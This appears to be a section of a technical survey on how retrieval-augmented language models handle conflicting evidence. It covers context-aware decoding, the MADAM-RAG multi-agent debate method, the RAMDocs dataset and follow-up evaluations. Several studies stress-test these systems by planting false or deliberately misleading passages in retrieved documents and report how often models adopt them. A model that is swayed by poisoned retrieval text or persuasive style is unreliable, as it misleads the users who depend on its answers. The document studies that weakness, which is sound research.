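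NWCAD uses the JSD more cautiously than AdaCAD does, since a low value only suggests that the context can be ignored. But a high value still leads NWCAD to favor the context, so a false passage that strongly contradicts the model usually prevails. The objection from GRACE still applies.

### How models weigh outside evidence

CAD and AdaCAD both rest on the idea that models give their memory too much weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this weight in open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. They recorded how probable a model found an answer before anyone proposed it. They then presented the answer as a user's remark or a tool's output and measured its probability again. The results roughly fit a simple rule for the odds between the proposed answer and an alternative:

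final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the evidence

A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w = 1. Its push would depend on how reliable the source is and how likely it is to make that particular mistake. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so every model discounted its own prior view. The discount was larger when the answer came from a tool than from a user.

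Suppose a model favours its own answer by 9 to 1 over the only alternative, which comes from a source that is right four times out of five. The source's report favours the alternative by only 4 to 1, so the model should keep its answer. With w = 0.4, however, the 9 to 1 shrinks to about 2.4 to 1, and the model switches.

AdaCAD would discount the prior view further. Putting the rule into AdaCAD's formula changes the weight on the prior view from w to (1 + α) × w − α. With w = 0.4 and α = 0.35, that weight falls to 0.19, while the push from the evidence grows by 35%. This helps if the source is reliable but does harm otherwise. The calculation is only a guide, since Kawada and Kellis tested short proposed answers rather than retrieved passages.

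Models also accepted wrong answers more readily when they already leaned towards them. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone else proposed it, compared with 6% for comparable wrong answers. A source that shares a model's misconceptions is therefore especially likely to mislead it, and produces little disagreement for a method like AdaCAD to detect.

A model may use a proposed answer even when it can tell that the answer is wrong. In logic puzzles where checking a solution is easy, all twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid solutions that they had rejected when asked only to check them. Most did almost no working before they answered. Gemma 4 31B was an exception on two kinds of science problem, where it adopted 45% of wrong answers when it worked briefly and 21% when it worked longest. Better evidence about a source would therefore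 not be enough for most of these models, because they would also have to use that evidence in their final answers.

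## MADAM-RAG: ambiguity, misinformation and noise across several documents

AdaCAD and competing methods treat the context as a single text that either agrees or disagrees with the model. But a search usually returns several passages, and if they contradict each other, following the context no longer determines the answer. Wang and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG (Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG) for this situation.

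### Why documents disagree

The paper's question about Michael Jordan's birth year comes with four documents.

| Document | Content | Cause of conflict | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basketball player, born in 1963 | Ambiguity | Give 1963 |
| 2 | A professor of the same name, born in 1956 | Ambiguity | Give 1956 as well |
| 3 | The basketball player, born in 1998 | Misinformation | Leave out 1998 |
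| 4 | The player's college and early professional career | Noise | Ignore |

Ambiguity means the question could refer to more than one person or thing, each with its own correct answer, so the response should include all of those answers. Misinformation is a false answer, which the response should leave out. Noise is text that is irrelevant or too low in quality to help.

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, divides conflicts differently. Its "complementary information" category includes ambiguity, and misinformation has its own category, but irrelevant results don't count as a conflict. The study adds two causes that MADAM-RAG does not address. When some sources are out of date, the response should give priority to the newest, and when sources disagree about an opinion or a research finding, it should describe the dispute neutrally.

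Expert annotators sorted the Google results for 458 questions into these categories and found 115 disputes over opinions or research, 62 cases of outdated information and only 5 of misinformation. The questions came from datasets chosen for their conflicts, so the counts do not show how common each cause is in everyday searches.

When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct category of conflict, the share of responses that handled the conflict appropriately rose by 24 points on average. The gain was only 9 points when the models had to identify the category themselves, and the best model identified it correctly 65.3% of the time.

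Newer models still have trouble when sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini contradictory search results on 100 contentious questions. For about 51% of the claims in its responses, some documents supported the claim and others contradicted it. Instructing the model to give a more balanced answer lowered this only to about 50%.

### The RAMDocs dataset

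Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs to combine ambiguity, misinformation and noise. They took 500 questions from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about different people, places or things that share a name, and kept one to three correct answers for each. They then used web search to find one to three passages, of up to 100 words each, supporting each answer. They deliberately varied the number of passages, so one correct answer may have three supporting passages and another only one.

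They then added up to two false passages per question, made by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages. The average question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise. Since the average is only 0.61 false documents per question, at least 39% of the questions must have none.

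Scoring is strict. A response is correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

### How the debate works

MADAM-RAG needs no training. Each agent is a copy of the same model with its own prompt, and the agents differ only in which document they have read. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question and one document. It writes an answer and an explanation without seeing the other documents.
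2. The aggregator, a further call to the same model, reads all the agents' answers and explanations. It writes a list of the answers it considers correct and gives its reasons.
3. Each agent receives this summary along with its own document, and either keeps its answer or revises it.
4. The aggregator reads the new answers and writes a new summary. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds at most, and the last summary is the response.

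A question with five or six documents can therefore take about 20 model calls, compared with one for an ordinary RAG system.

MADAM-RAG separates the documents to protect answers that few of them support. If a single prompt contained three passages about the basketball player and one about the professor, the model might overlook the professor. In MADAM-RAG, the passage about the professor has its own agent, and that agent's answer reaches the aggregator no matter how many passages are about the player.

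### What could rule out 1998

Documents 1 and 3 are about the same man and differ only on his birth year. According to Wang and colleagues, the third agent fails to justify 1998 when challenged, and the aggregator then discards that answer. But the first and third agents can both cite their documents, so something else has to decide between the two years.

In this case, other facts in the documents are enough to show that Jordan wasn't born in 1998. Document 1 mentions that he played in the NBA from 1984 to 2003, and document 4, which is meant to be noise, records a college championship in 1982. But the aggregator doesn't need to infer the error, because its prompt includes the Jordan question as a worked example with 1998 already marked as wrong. The example's only explanation is that 1963 is the correct information. The prompt for the ordinary RAG system contains the same example, so it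 gives MADAM-RAG no unfair advantage.

Real search results sometimes contain similar clues. Cattan and colleagues found one page that gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*. Another gave 4 April as the premiere and 30 May as the finale, which explains the first page's mistake.

Many conflicts come with no such clue. If one passage gives 23 episodes for a season of *Chicago Fire* and another gives 10, the text alone may not resolve the conflict. Counting passages would favour the most frequent answer, a bias MADAM-RAG tries to avoid. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* reports that information about who published each passage helps fact-checking systems. It could help here too, but MADAM-RAG's prompts don't include a publisher or a date.

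In such cases, the model may well use its own knowledge to break the tie. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for questions that the model could already answer from memory. A large language model has almost certainly learned when Michael Jordan was born, though, and the prompts contain no instruction to ignore that knowledge. If the inference is right, MADAM-RAG will be least reliable on recent or obscure facts, which are the main reason for retrieving documents.

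### Results on three datasets

Besides RAMDocs, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguity, and 1,000 from FaithEval, whose documents contradict each other although only one answer is correct. According to *Thomson* (2026), a model passes the original FaithEval by reporting the conflict. Wang and colleagues instead required the model to give the correct answer and leave out the false one.

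They compared MADAM-RAG with plain prompting, which puts all the documents into one prompt, and with Astute RAG. In Astute RAG, the model first writes passages from its own memory. It then sorts these passages and the retrieved documents into groups whose contents agree, proposes an answer from each group and selects the most reliable answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method, accuracy (%) | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
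|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Plain prompting | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |

The paper's abstract highlights gains of 15.8 points on FaithEval, measured against plain prompting, and 11.4 on AmbigDocs, measured against Astute RAG. In each case, that was the weaker of the two baselines. Against the stronger baseline on each dataset, MADAM-RAG gained 6.0 points on FaithEval, 4.0 on AmbigDocs and 1.8 on RAMDocs.

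The 1.8-point difference on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The gain was larger with Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 26.4% with MADAM-RAG and 20.8% with Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also had the highest score with all three models on all three datasets, which would be surprising if it made no difference.

It is less clear whether MADAM-RAG can identify the correct document. In an example of FaithEval's conflicts in *Thomson*, two documents disagree about a character's name. A system that read both documents correctly and picked one at random would score 50% on such questions. MADAM-RAG scored 43.1% on FaithEval with Llama, 57.7% with Qwen and 38.5% with GPT-4o mini. Some of its advantage over plain prompting may come from giving one answer where plain prompting lists both.

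### What the aggregator and the debate add

Wang and colleagues also ran the system with fewer rounds and without the aggregator. Without the aggregator, the response is all the agents' answers joined together. With it, Llama 3.3 70B scored 37.8% on FaithEval after one round and 43.1% after three. About two thirds of the gain over plain prompting came before the agents had seen each other's answers.

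Some agents give up false answers during the debate. Without an aggregator, a false answer stays in the response unless its agent drops it, yet accuracy on FaithEval rose by 21.1 points between the first round and the third. The paper is inconsistent about first-round accuracy without an aggregator. It reports 30.0% in one place, but elsewhere attributes a 19-point gain to the aggregator, which would imply 18.8%. The lower figure fits better, because adding 21.1 points to 30.0% would put the version without an aggregator well above the full system. If 18.8% is right, that version reaches 39.9% after three rounds, only about 3 points below the full system.

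On RAMDocs, the aggregator matters more than the extra rounds. Wang and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision (the share of given answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that are given). In the first round, the aggregator raised F1 from 59.79 to 68.63. Three rounds without an aggregator added only 3.62 points. With the aggregator and all three rounds, precision was 68.57%, so nearly a third of the answers given were still wrong. Recall fell slightly, which Wang and colleagues consider acceptable because repeating a falsehood can do more harm than omitting a correct answer.

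Two further tests used 200 questions each, with two correct answers per question. In one, every document was accurate, but a single document supported one answer while one to three supported the other. Plain prompting's performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, and MADAM-RAG's fell less. This supports giving each document its own agent.

In the other test, each correct answer had one document, and the researchers added one to three documents that all supported the same false answer. Scores for plain prompting and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it was the highest at every level of misinformation. A lone document may contain a truth the others missed or an error of its own, and three that agree may have copied the same mistake, so the number of documents supporting an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

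### Korn's test on ordinary questions

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and compared it with three other designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions. Plain RAG put ten retrieved passages in one prompt. An agentic system could search again and reword its queries. A recursive language model wrote code to examine a much larger collection, typically about 2,600 passages. For each question, Korn then added to the collection one ordinary-looking passage with a false answer.

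| Design | Correct before the false passage was added (%) | Failed when the false passage was retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0 | 49.3 |
| Agentic system | 92.4 | 14.9 |
| Recursive language model | 91.5 | 16.1 |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6 | 44.7 |

The last column covers only questions the design had previously answered correctly. A response fails if it contains the false answer and does not settle on the correct one. The difference between MADAM-RAG and plain RAG is within the margin of error.

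The agentic system's advantage suggests that finding more evidence helps more than further discussion. Another search can find passages that confirm or contradict a disputed one, whereas MADAM-RAG's agents discuss the same ten passages in every round.

Before Korn added any false passages, MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. It listed several answers without choosing one in 29.6% of cases and gave no usable answer in 11.7%. Korn attributes this to the agents' difficulty in agreeing. The aggregator's prompt may also contribute, since the aggregator is instructed to give all possible correct answers, or "unknown" if there are none. That suits RAMDocs, but most of Korn's questions have a single expected answer.

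The same habit explains many of the failures. In a harder test with passages written to mislead, MADAM-RAG failed on 478 of the 921 questions but gave an outright wrong answer to only 14. In most of the other failures, it listed the true and false answers side by side. Plain RAG gave 668 outright wrong answers. Once retrieved, the misleading passages were no more effective against MADAM-RAG than ordinary false ones, but they raised plain RAG's failure rate by 32 points. The debate may filter out persuasive wording, though it often leaves the factual dispute unresolved.

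Korn warns against judging the original method by these results. Wang and colleagues did not use GPT-5-mini, which probably knew many of the answers already. Korn also followed the published MADAM-RAG code, which differs from the paper's description by showing the agents each other's raw answers between rounds instead of the aggregator's summary. Korn describes the 56.6% as well below the original performance, but the two are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues did not test Natural Questions, and their scores for MADAM-RAG ranged from 26.4% to 63.0% on questions chosen for their conflicts.

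### Reading each document alone

A debate can only use what the agents find in their documents. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, examined this extraction step with 300 Chinese and English test cases built from RAMDocs. Their system keeps one model call per document but replaces the debate with fixed rules. If all the extracted answers match, it gives that answer. If they differ, it lists the conflict, and if it finds no answer, it abstains.

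With Qwen2.5 7B, X-MADAM-RAG scored 96.7%, compared with 87.0% for plain prompting. But a simple program that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" scored 100% without a language model, because the passages followed fixed templates. When Kang and colleagues removed the templates from a sample of 100 cases, the program's score fell to zero and X-MADAM-RAG's to 30%, while plain prompting scored 65% and a version that grouped the documents by language scored 68%.

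When the researchers supplied the correct answer for each document, the same rules scored 100%. The failures therefore came from reading the documents, not from combining the answers. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may read single passages much better. Still, the result suggests a drawback of separating documents, since a model that sees them all together can use one to interpret another.

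### Presentation and consensus

When two agents disagree about a fact, the aggregator may have little to compare except how convincing their explanations are. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models often judge this by style. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and varied how one source, an analyst, presented a figure.

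A plausible description of the analyst's method moved the models' estimates towards the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. When only the analyst disagreed, impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra effect of valid ones. One such statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. All six models identified that flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In a thread where the consensus was about 82% and the analyst's figure was 49%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a similar interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%.

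Presentation mattered much less when other sources agreed with the analyst, although the measure of influence is also less sensitive in that case. MADAM-RAG is designed to protect sources that stand alone, and a confident explanation might earn such a source more trust than its evidence deserves, though Pradhan and Goley did not test MADAM-RAG. Instructions to check the statistics did not solve the problem. Even when a checklist named the exact errors, the models that became more sceptical of impossible statistics also trusted valid ones less.
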